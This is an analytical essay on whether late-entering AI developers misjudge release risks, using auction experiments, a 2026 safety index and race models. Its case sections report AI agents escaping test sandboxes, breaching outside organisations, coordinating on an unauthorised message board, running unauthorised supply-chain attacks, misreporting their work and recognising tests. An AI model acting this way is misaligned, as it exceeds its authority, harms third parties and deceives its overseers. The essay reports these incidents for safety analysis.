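The developer would not bear most of the harm either, and someone who keeps the gains but not the full losses has good reason to gamble. Hansen and Lott suggested that laboratory bidders might be overbidding deliberately for this reason, because they could never lose more than the cash they had been given. Kagel and Levin answered that the bidders' balances were large enough to make this unprofitable. In simulations with an ε of $30, a balance of $4.50 was sufficient, and 48 of 50 bidders always had at least that much. Lind and Plott made participants who ended in debt work it off by photocopying and running errands, and the winner's curse persisted.

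Hansen and Lott were probably wrong about the students, but their argument applies better to an AI developer, because a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth. A developer that gambled for this reason would be more willing to take risks, not more mistaken about them, so feedback about its estimates would not change its decision.

Learning from a mistake also requires surviving it. About 40% of novice bidders went bankrupt within nine auctions, but they could go home and perhaps return for another session. After an irreversible harm from AI, developers may not get another chance, and those that had held back would suffer too.

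Some AI harms meet these conditions. If a model gives customers wrong answers or writes faulty code, the developer hears about it quickly and often, and loses business. Developers may become good at judging such harms, but the bidding experiments give little reason to expect that skill to carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened.

Bidders in the laboratory did better when they could learn about each other's estimates, and this improvement did not depend on losing money first. In an open auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and everyone can see when others drop out. Novices in groups of four, with an ε of $6, lost an average of 58 cents in these auctions, compared with $2.13 when bids were secret. In groups of seven, they lost $1.87 instead of $3.85. In other open auctions, with six bidders and an ε of $12, Kagel and Levin announced the lowest signal before bidding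 began. Winners then made an average profit of $1.56, compared with a loss of $1.55 without the announcement. The difference is only weakly significant, but it is what one would expect if hearing the most pessimistic estimate makes the most optimistic bidder reconsider.

Developers could do something similar by exchanging risk estimates before anyone releases a model. The bidders, however, could trust the announcement because it came from the experimenters. Kagel and Levin note that some economists suspected oil companies of complaining about the winner's curse to persuade rivals that they were overbidding and so buy the next lease more cheaply. A late entrant has a similar reason to doubt a leading developer's warning that releasing a model is dangerous.

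## How much risk evidence leading and late-entering AI developers have

Nobody has measured the noise in an AI developer's risk estimates. That would require comparing a series of past estimates with the true risks, which are unknown for catastrophes. The best available substitute is to compare the evidence behind the estimates, meaning which dangers a developer tested for, whether outsiders also tested, and how many people did the work. Most developers behind the leaders report far less of this evidence than the leaders do, though it is harder to judge how much less they know.

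### What nine developers report

The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from public documents, but the staff also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, without fixed weights, and the staff averaged their grades.

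The overall scores run from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and an A is worth 4. These scores are a poor guide to how noisy a developer's risk estimate is, because they also reflect whistleblowing policies, military contracts and privacy. Two indicators are whether a company returned the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence for now. A company could do well on all of these measures without testing for dangerous abilities.

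The risk assessment domain comes closer. The table shows its grade beside the facts available to the experts. The five dangers are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misalignment and manipulation.

| Developer and model | Dangers tested, out of five | Outside testers named | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Published safety framework | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
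| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 1 | 46 | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 4 | 5 | 28 | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 3 | 40 | Yes | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 4 | 8 | 9 | Yes | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 4 | None | 0 | Yes | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 0 | None | 0 | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | 0 | None | 4 | No | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | 0 | None | 0 | No | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 0 | None | 0 | No | F |

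xAI and OpenAI both tested for four dangers, but the depth of their tests differed greatly. For hacking, xAI used two existing benchmarks, while OpenAI ran capture-the-flag exercises, a benchmark of known software flaws, attacks on 15 simulated networks and an open-ended search for flaws in widely used software. For biology, OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5 with PhD holders, 19 on one set of questions and 12 on another. One of the experts complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had no data on automated AI research.

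The length of a safety report is not much better as a measure. For danger tests, the Future of Life Institute cites 56 pages of Meta's report on Muse Spark, 26 pages of OpenAI's on GPT-5.5 and three pages of xAI's on Grok 4.1. Three pages cannot describe much testing. But Google DeepMind's document on Gemini 3.1 Pro has about one page on these tests and refers readers to an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, and the experts graded Google DeepMind above Meta.

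A longer list of outside testers doesn't mean closer scrutiny either. Meta named eight, but one measured how well the model resisted harmful requests and another tested its robustness to jailbreaks. Those tests are useful, but Meta can learn little from them about what the model could do without its safeguards. Anthropic named only AISI, which tested Opus 4.7 for both hacking and misalignment. Outside testers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had at most two to three weeks of continuous access before release. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers finished only after its own staff were already using the model widely, whereas Meta's finished before wide internal use.

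The leaders' evidence has gaps too. None of the nine developers reported an independent review of its own danger tests. None ran a human uplift trial (a controlled experiment comparing what people can do with and without a model's help) on the model in the table. Anthropic had run such trials on the previous version of Opus, and an industry body had organised one that included an older Gemini model. On the experts' scale, a C stands for partial assessments of uneven quality, so a C+ does little to show that the leaders' estimates are precise.

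### Frameworks and safety staff

Five of the nine developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if the results are bad. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that had done so, including Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere, which the Index does not cover. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not published one when METR compiled the list, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

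Publishing a framework is much easier than following it. METR's *Published company policies* offers an example draft for developers that have not yet reached the frontier. A framework also reflects a developer's threshold more than its noise, since it describes how the company will respond to evidence it may not have gathered yet. The experts thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause, in some cases because competitors might not pause. A company that weakens its promise becomes more willing to take risks, though its risk estimate may be as good as before.

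Safety staffing would be a more direct measure, because people have to design the tests and interpret the results. The survey asked each company how many technical staff work on its safety teams, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI instead listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named their teams. Z.ai's number therefore can't be compared with theirs, though disclosing it makes Z.ai look worse than the companies that gave none.

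Published safety research is a rough proxy for how much risk evidence a developer has. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for 114 of the 127 safety papers in the table. Most of the count comes from a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, which the Future of Life Institute extended to later papers and to companies he had not covered. The list could easily miss work published in Chinese, and a company may test its own models carefully without writing papers about safety. Missed papers alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 114 to 0, but the counts reflect a company's research programme, not the evidence behind a particular release.

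### How quickly late entrants catch up

Late entrants can be close behind the leaders in ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the strongest models by about four months. In July, AISI put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier models. These figures are for the best open-weight models, so most late entrants will be further behind, and the lag may differ on other kinds of task.

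There is no agreed date on which a developer reaches the frontier. Hacking ability provides some of the clearest dates, because three developers have released or announced models with roughly similar hacking skill.

| Developer and model | When it appeared | What the developer published about hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | A system card and a separate assessment of its hacking skill |
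| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Four kinds of internal test, with results from three outside testers |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | A warning about its hacking skill, two weeks before the release of the weights |

Epoch AI's estimate matches both the four-month gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 and the gap between GLM-5.2 and the Anthropic model that CAISI judged similar to it.

A short lag limits how much a late entrant can learn by watching others. If models of a new kind caused a serious accident once every five years on average, a late entrant four months behind the leader would have only a 6% chance of seeing one before it caught up. The late entrant can still read the leader's findings, but these describe a different model, usually one with safeguards that a developer can't enforce after publishing a model's weights.

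Developers that publish weights therefore need more evidence than those that sell access. OpenAI trained a version of its open-weight model gpt-oss to excel at dangerous tasks. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had not done this for GPT-5.5 because testing a version with its refusals removed was enough when the weights would stay private. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all publish weights, but none reported danger tests for the models in the table.

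Government testers only partly fill this gap. CAISI and AISI examined GPT-5.5 before its release, so OpenAI could consider their findings when deciding whether to release it. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, but the results arrive too late to affect the developer's release decision. The developer may still use them for its next model.

### What missing evidence can and cannot show

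A developer may know more than it publishes. Z.ai's survey answers describe work that its public documents don't mention. It said it had formal rules for managing the risks of using its models internally, covering hacking, scheming, situational awareness and AI research. It also said it had tested its latest flagship model by training it to excel at potentially dangerous tasks in one area, deception and autonomy. OpenAI skipped this kind of test for GPT-5.5. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release, so its public documents had none to report.

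The Future of Life Institute could not check these answers and assumes that companies report truthfully. It acknowledges that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice when so little information is public. This is hardest for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, which did not return the survey. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the assessment did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That might be a fair complaint about questions on internal controls, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not reported what its models can do.

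Chinese law is another possible reason for silence. Chinese companies must carry out security assessments before launching some services, and they have less reason to publish voluntary commitments when they answer to regulators directly. However, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addressed dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control. A draft standard in Shanghai would require developers to test models for hacking but was not yet in force. Chinese developers may therefore have unpublished test results that contain little evidence about the gravest risks.

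Some public evidence of risk is not labelled as such. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, to show the model's ability. Anthropic used 1,507 tasks from the same benchmark to assess the risks of Opus 4.7. A hacking score is equally informative under either label, so the zero for Z.ai in the first table slightly understates what the company knew. The experts also credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

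A developer that has published many tests can still have a noisy risk estimate. Anthropic wrote that the strongest models had nearly exhausted its capture-the-flag hacking exercises. Once every new model gets almost full marks, repeating the exercises provides little evidence of how dangerous the latest one is. Anthropic also admitted that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 crossed its threshold for helping someone make known biological or chemical weapons, and applied strong safeguards anyway. Its conclusion that the model could not yet automate AI research rested partly on the judgement of a senior safety official who had talked to staff and watched their work. Applying safeguards and using this kind of judgement are reasonable ways to handle uncertainty.

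The leading developers' estimates are probably not independent either. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, worked on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Meta also both hired SecureBio for biology and Irregular for hacking. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI used the same published virology test. Errors shared through these evaluators and tests make the estimate of a developer outside the group more likely to differ from the rest, whether it is more optimistic or more pessimistic.

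Suppose that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had twice the noise of the other five developers, and that all nine made independent errors and took their estimates at face value. One of the four would then hold the most optimistic estimate 71% of the time, compared with 44% if all nine were equally noisy. The ratio of two is an assumption, and it can't be measured from the Index. The Index ranks developers by reported evidence, and that ranking could be right even if the differences in noise are small.

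The Index also goes out of date quickly. Its July edition covered GLM-5, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Editions are six months apart, longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the lag. By the time the experts have graded a late entrant's evidence, the company may have a much stronger model and a different set of tests.

### Late, under-resourced and poorly informed

A developer that enters late can still have plenty of money, and a rich developer can still know little about its own model. *Late* refers to when a developer reached frontier capability. *Under-resourced* means that it lacks the people or money to test its models thoroughly. *Poorly informed* means that its risk estimate rests on little evidence, and only this directly makes the estimate noisy.

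Meta arrived later than the three leaders but had more than a little evidence about risk. It has ample money and reported extensive testing of Muse Spark, and its grade for risk assessment is nearer to the leaders' than to the bottom of the table.

xAI and Alibaba Cloud have wealthy backers, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain why they reported so little. The experts found no sign of a substantial safety team at xAI. A company that could afford to look for danger and doesn't may believe there is little to find, or may be willing to accept whatever is there. Its estimate may still be noisy, but the explanation for the thin evidence would then be optimism or a taste for risk. More money would not necessarily improve its tests.

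Judging by the public record, Mistral is poorly informed about risk, but it is doubtful that it is a late entrant. The Future of Life Institute chose companies partly to represent each region, and Mistral is the only European one. If its models remain well behind the frontier, it may not need the same tests yet. The experts also noted that its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. A developer with weak evidence relies heavily on its prior beliefs, so an optimistic estimate from Mistral could mostly reflect what its leaders already believed.

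DeepSeek is a likelier fit for the under-resourced group. In April 2026, when the staff chose companies from Arena, a public ranking of models, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten. It released V4 afterwards. The company reported no danger tests, outside testers or safety papers. But it didn't answer the survey, so nobody outside the company knows how many people work on safety there, and placing it in this group is a guess.

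Of the nine, Z.ai is the only one with evidence on all three points. CAISI's comparison shows that it was about four months behind on hacking. It reported a safety team of "10+" people focused on its products, and it reported no danger tests or outside testers for GLM-5. Even Z.ai fits the pattern only loosely, because "10+" has no upper limit and the team may have help from elsewhere in the company. By August, Z.ai knew enough about GLM-5.3's hacking skill to warn the public about it. The company may therefore have been fairly well informed about hacking but poorly informed about biological weapons, for which it had published no test details.

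The developers most likely to fit all three descriptions may be missing from the Index, which covers only nine companies. MiniMax and 01.AI, for example, agreed to the Seoul commitments, but METR listed them among the companies that had not published a safety framework. A small company that first reached the frontier next month would have no grade, no survey answers and perhaps no published tests, so observers would know less about its estimates than about those of any company in the table.

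## Cases of developers acting on strong and weak evidence

Gathering more evidence makes a developer safer only if the evidence can change its decisions. OpenAI gave a fairly clear example in September 2026, when it dropped a model shortly before its planned release because of its own test results.

### Two releases that waited

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, in October. Internal tests had shown that the new model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI also knew that the model had become less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to proceed without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

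OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model the day before its annual developer conference, where it had launched new models in the past. It did not put a figure on the risk, but Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between a model that gives up when a task becomes difficult and one that carries on beyond what the user authorised.

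Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. It had paused that training in September, when a different model bypassed its internet restrictions.

In a passage of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, so OpenAI either found the remaining fault mild or was willing to accept it. OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests, and thezvi argues that because this makes the scores harder to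 trust, similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

Political pressure may also have made OpenAI more cautious. The cancellation came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and after a summer of incidents involving OpenAI's own agents. With a stricter threshold, OpenAI could have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even if its risk estimate had been the same as for earlier models. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the same month, when the worst of those incidents was already public, so the test results are probably why it released one model and cancelled the other.

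Meta's delay is harder to interpret. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had postponed Muse by several months for further safety tests and security reviews. ETV Bharat calls Muse a model, but Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent. In his post, Zuckerberg didn't say what Meta had found, how dangerous it thought an earlier launch would have been, or what it changed during the delay.

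He told the story days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down. He used it to argue that each developer can set its own pace. His account is plausible, since Meta had hired eight outside testers for its Muse Spark model. But companies delay products for many reasons, and the reason he gave was the one that best supported his argument.

### Two late entrants that went ahead

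SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.6 in August. The Indian Express's *SpaceXAI unveils Grok 4.6, claims frontier-level performance at lower cost* (2026) reports that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely used index of model ability. SpaceXAI said it had expanded its safety testing, with broader evaluations before launch and further tests by outsiders. Its earlier testing had been limited, since its published hacking assessment for Grok 4.1 consisted of two existing benchmarks.

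The company gave no estimate of the remaining risk. It said its safeguards balanced usefulness with security and still let Grok 4.6 fix software vulnerabilities and help with AI research. It charged the same price as for the previous version and released the model in two coding products. Less than six weeks later it launched Grok 4.7, which Deutscher (2026) reported under the headline *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

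SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 about a week after its founder, Elon Musk, backed the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. If Musk meant what he said, a low estimate of the danger from AI in general doesn't explain the launch. SpaceXAI may have thought Grok 4.7 less dangerous than its rivals' models, or seen little point in stopping alone.

Z.ai knew more about the main danger of its model, GLM-5.3, because it had warned of the model's hacking skill. It judged that publication would help defenders and released the weights after a two-week delay. The wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October could mean that defenders were finding flaws first, as Z.ai had hoped, or that attackers had more flaws to exploit.

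Anthropic had made the opposite decision about a similarly skilled model, so ignorance of that skill can't explain Z.ai's choice. Z.ai may still have had noisy estimates of how much defenders would gain or how much damage attackers would do, or it may have been more willing to accept the danger.

DeepSeek's release of V4 looks like a purer example of acting on weak evidence, because DeepSeek reported no danger tests. But it also didn't explain its reasoning, so there is no risk estimate to compare with the decision.

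### The best-known accidents happened to the leaders

The best-documented cases of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more safety staff and published evidence than most of their rivals. If poorly informed developers make the worst mistakes, we might instead have expected them to cause the worst accidents of 2026.

In July OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. It had presumably judged the test safe enough to run. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that two models broke out, gained internet access and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised.

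OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers unintended communication between agents, along with alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research.

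AISI's simulations ranked the two models the other way round. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's protections against hacking switched off. Both tests concerned whether a model stays within its authorised limits. A developer that had seen only one of them would have been badly misled about the other, so even the best-informed developers can have noisy estimates.

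Anthropic disclosed its own accidents in July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In April, Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skill. Anthropic clearly took the danger seriously, but limiting public access to one model did nothing to secure the environments where it tested others.

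These accidents don't contradict the mathematics, which concerns who will hold the lowest estimate of a shared danger, but they do make it less important in practice. According to Mint's report on the scrapped release, many known incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to publish. A rule focused on release decisions by poorly informed late entrants would have prevented none of those incidents.

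### Why the record may flatter late entrants

Better-staffed developers may report more incidents because they detect more, whereas a developer without monitoring would have nothing to report. When an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, the company's monitoring flagged it after 15 minutes, though OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past actions and has warned that it may find more incidents, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

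Suppose a leading developer has 10 incidents and detects and publishes 80% of them, while a late entrant has 30 and publishes 20%. The public would hear about eight incidents at the leader and six at the late entrant, and would conclude that the leader was more dangerous.

This explanation doesn't cover every case, because some victims found out for themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Australian government and the United Nations also discovered that OpenAI's agents had gained access to their websites. If agents from late entrants were breaking into systems on a similar scale, some of their victims should have noticed too.

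But victims can notice a break-in without learning who was responsible. OpenAI could connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack because it had records and the staff to check them. If a developer keeps poor records, its victims might not find out who caused an intrusion.

Late entrants may also have had fewer accidents because they do less testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, and Anthropic's breaches happened during tests too. A developer that never measures how well its agents can hack avoids this danger but knows less about the model it releases. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor measure of how carefully a developer works, unless we also know how many agents it ran, on which tasks, and what share of their actions anyone checked.

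### Do leaders matter more than followers?

Even if followers misjudge risks more often, leaders' mistakes may matter more. The first developer to reach a new level of ability has no earlier release to learn from. By the time a follower catches up, defenders may have repaired the most exposed systems, and criminals may already have another way to get the same ability. The follower's release may then add little harm, even if its risk estimate is badly wrong.

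The leading developers' own assessments support part of this argument. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical level for hacking and says the model is the company's first release to reach its High level for AI self-improvement. If the danger grows with ability, the leading developers currently make the most dangerous decisions.

In the earlier comparison, a careful developer went ahead with a mildly harmful release 2.3% of the time and a noisy one 30.9% of the time. The noisy developer errs more than 13 times as often, but if the careful developer's mistakes did 20 times as much damage because nobody had prepared for them, the careful developer would cause more harm on average.

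The argument is weaker when the leader restricts access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so anyone else who wanted a model as skilled at hacking had to look elsewhere. Even if another company built a similar model months earlier, a follower that publishes weights can be the first to give everyone unrestricted access, which is the step that matters most for misuse.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) represent the balance between leaders and followers as a number, γ. In their model, developers race to build a powerful technology, and overall safety is a weighted sum, with weight γ on the winner's investment in safety and 1 − γ on everyone else's combined. Suppose the winner's investment is 0.9, the loser's is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one minus the weighted sum. The chance of disaster is then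 10% if only the winner matters (γ = 1), 18% if γ is 0.8, and 30% if γ is 0.5.

Emery and colleagues find that for plausible values of γ, the risk of disaster rises steadily as more weight falls on the losers. They give two reasons. The losers tend to be less capable developers, which cut more corners on safety than capable leaders do. And when safety depends on everyone's combined effort, each developer has a reason to contribute less and rely on the others. The value of γ probably differs between dangers. It should be close to 1 for an accident that only the most capable model could cause, and much lower for misuse that any sufficiently capable open-weight model would allow.

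### Developers that see the danger and go ahead anyway

In that race model, developers that are behind take more risk even though they judge it correctly. Each developer starts with capability x and chooses a safety level s, which lowers its performance in the race to x − s. In an older version of the model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the developer with the highest performance always wins, and the winner's technology causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

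Suppose the leader has a capability of 1 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, so its performance is 0.2 and its risk of disaster is 20%. A laggard with a capability of 0.7 can win only by choosing a safety level below 0.5 and accepting a risk of more than 50%. Developers in the model may be uncertain about their own and their rivals' capability, but they know exactly how dangerous each level of safety is.

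Emery and colleagues model winning as a probability that depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. In a standard formula of this type, a developer whose performance is 0.3 below its rival's wins 43% of the time if m is 1 and 5% of the time if m is 10. When races are less decisive, laggards win more often, which raises the risk because laggards cut corners. But cutting corners also helps less, so many developers invest more in safety.

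Which effect is stronger depends partly on what developers know about one another. Developers that know they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close behind a rival cut corners to overtake it. By this reasoning, the most worrying late entrants are a few months behind the leaders, and a developer with no hope of catching up may be less dangerous. The draft's formal model has only two developers and a single race, whereas real developers compete over a series of AI models and can share a market.

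A simpler calculation shows why a laggard might accept a risk that a leader refuses, even without a race. Suppose a release would make either company worth 100 if it went well and 0 if it caused a catastrophe. Without the release, the leader is worth 90 and the laggard 20. If each cares only about its own value, the leader should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 10% and the laggard one of up to 80%. If both estimated the risk at 30%, the laggard would release and the leader would not.

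Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally. Suppose that deployment has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each competitor loses 100, and that the first to deploy otherwise wins a prize worth 20. A developer that deploys first can expect 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100, which is −16. If its rival deploys first instead, it bears the same risk with no chance of the prize, so it can expect −30. It therefore does better by deploying first, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed.

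If the loss from the catastrophe is ten times as large, these figures become −286 and −300. The difference is still 14, because the expected loss from the catastrophe appears in both and cancels out. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational competitors deploy even though they expect to lose, and shows that this region widens as the loss from the catastrophe grows.

The cancellation depends on the developer believing that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. If both could trust each other to wait, each would get zero, which is better than −16. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. In their model, competitors choose whether to cooperate before the race starts, while in Tan's they are already racing.

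Tan's argument also requires the catastrophe to be equally likely whoever deploys. If the rival is more careful and its deployment carries only a 10% risk, the developer would expect to lose 10 by letting the rival go first, compared with 16 by deploying itself. A laggard that knew it was careless should therefore let a careful leader win if the leader's risk was below 16%. Tan's argument works best for developers that think they are at least as careful as their rivals, and a developer with little evidence may wrongly think so.

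Tan's model also applies equally to leaders and laggards, so it doesn't explain why late entrants would take more risk. It doesn't fit ordinary releases very well either, because it assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and several companies now sell models of similar ability. The model predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI did pause training after its incidents, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that companies lacked adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. But within two months it had resumed training and released a stronger model, a few days before Anthropic was due to go public, so the incidents seem to have interrupted the race only briefly.

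### Telling a low estimate from a high tolerance

Racing can also make a developer's estimates noisier. A developer that is behind and saves time by testing less will know less about its model, so its willingness to take risks can cause its noisy estimate. Evidence that a developer released a model after little testing is therefore not enough to show whether it misjudged the danger or accepted it.

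A more useful case would show how a developer responded to good evidence that someone gave it for free. Suppose AISI tested a late entrant's model before release and found a 20% chance of serious harm, when the developer had estimated 2%. If the developer trusted the result, it would hold the model back if its threshold was 10% but release it if its threshold was 50%. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat similar, because the company changed its plan after the test results came in. Z.ai's two-week delay is not, because the company had already promised to publish when it began the extra work.

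If a developer brought a release forward after a rival's launch without having learned anything new about the danger, competition would explain the change better than a new risk estimate. A researcher would need internal records to establish that the developer had learned nothing new, since a company can learn about its own model at any time.

A developer's unnecessary refusals would also help show whether random error explains its releases. A developer that trusted raw estimates with noise of 2 would turn down a release worth +1 about 31% of the time, so it would approve ten such releases in a row only 2.5% of the time. A late entrant that had never held back a harmless model would more likely be an optimist or a risk-taker than a developer misled by random error.

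To tell those last two apart, an observer would have to compare the developer's private estimates with the danger that others later found. Public statements are a poor substitute for those estimates, because a company has a reason to sound relaxed if it wants to publish and alarmed if it wants its rivals to slow down.

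## What developers and experts say the risk is

Companies rarely publish the risk estimates behind a release, but several of their leaders have said how likely they think a catastrophe is. The few statements on record do not show the heads of the least informed companies giving the lowest estimates, which is the pattern to expect if thin evidence made developers more relaxed.

### Five heads of companies

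The table compares statements by five company heads with the risk assessment grades that outside experts gave their companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Dario Amodei's and Elon Musk's estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Dir.bg's *10% шанс AI да убие всички хора*, relaying Bloomberg, covers Sam Altman's remarks and Musk's support for Amodei's call to slow down. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* covers Demis Hassabis. Mark Zuckerberg's view comes from his September post about the delay to Muse.

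| Head of company | What he has said | Company's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The chance of a catastrophic outcome is 10% to 25% | C+ |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI could escape human control, and a 10% risk of wiping out humanity this decade is unacceptable | C+ |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Amodei's call to slow down is the right path | C+ |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each developer can set its own pace | D+ |
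| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | The risk is around 20%, and Amodei is right about slowing down | D- |

Musk's risk estimate falls within Amodei's range, even though his company entered late and has the lowest grade of the five. Zuckerberg sounds the most relaxed, but Meta reported far more testing than SpaceXAI. Altman's remark that a 10% risk is unacceptable is not an estimate, since he may think the real risk is higher or lower.

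Random error could still explain Musk's figure, because the noisiest developer is as likely to give the highest risk estimate as the lowest. For the same reason, noise alone would not make the heads of poorly informed companies state higher or lower risks on average, only more scattered ones. A correlation between how little a company knows and how much risk its head states would be evidence of bias.

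The comparison also lacks figures from the companies that matter most to it. Scribner collected none from the heads of Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, the four developers with an F for risk assessment. The Index's experts thought Mistral's leaders played down the danger, which fits the claim, but Mistral is only one of the four.

Figures from all nine companies in the Index would not settle the matter either, because a rank correlation across nine companies has to reach about 0.7 to pass the usual 5% test. It is even harder to detect the effect of noise on which developer is most optimistic. If one of five developers had twice the noise of the others, an observer would need all five developers' estimates for more than a hundred unrelated dangers to have an 80% chance of noticing that the noisier developer was the most optimistic unusually often.

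### What a stated number refers to

People who quote the same number may mean different things by it. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" for human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much lower bar, with examples of a catastrophic outcome including more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 272 experts surveyed for it in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. A developer could agree with every one of those judgements and still think extinction very unlikely.

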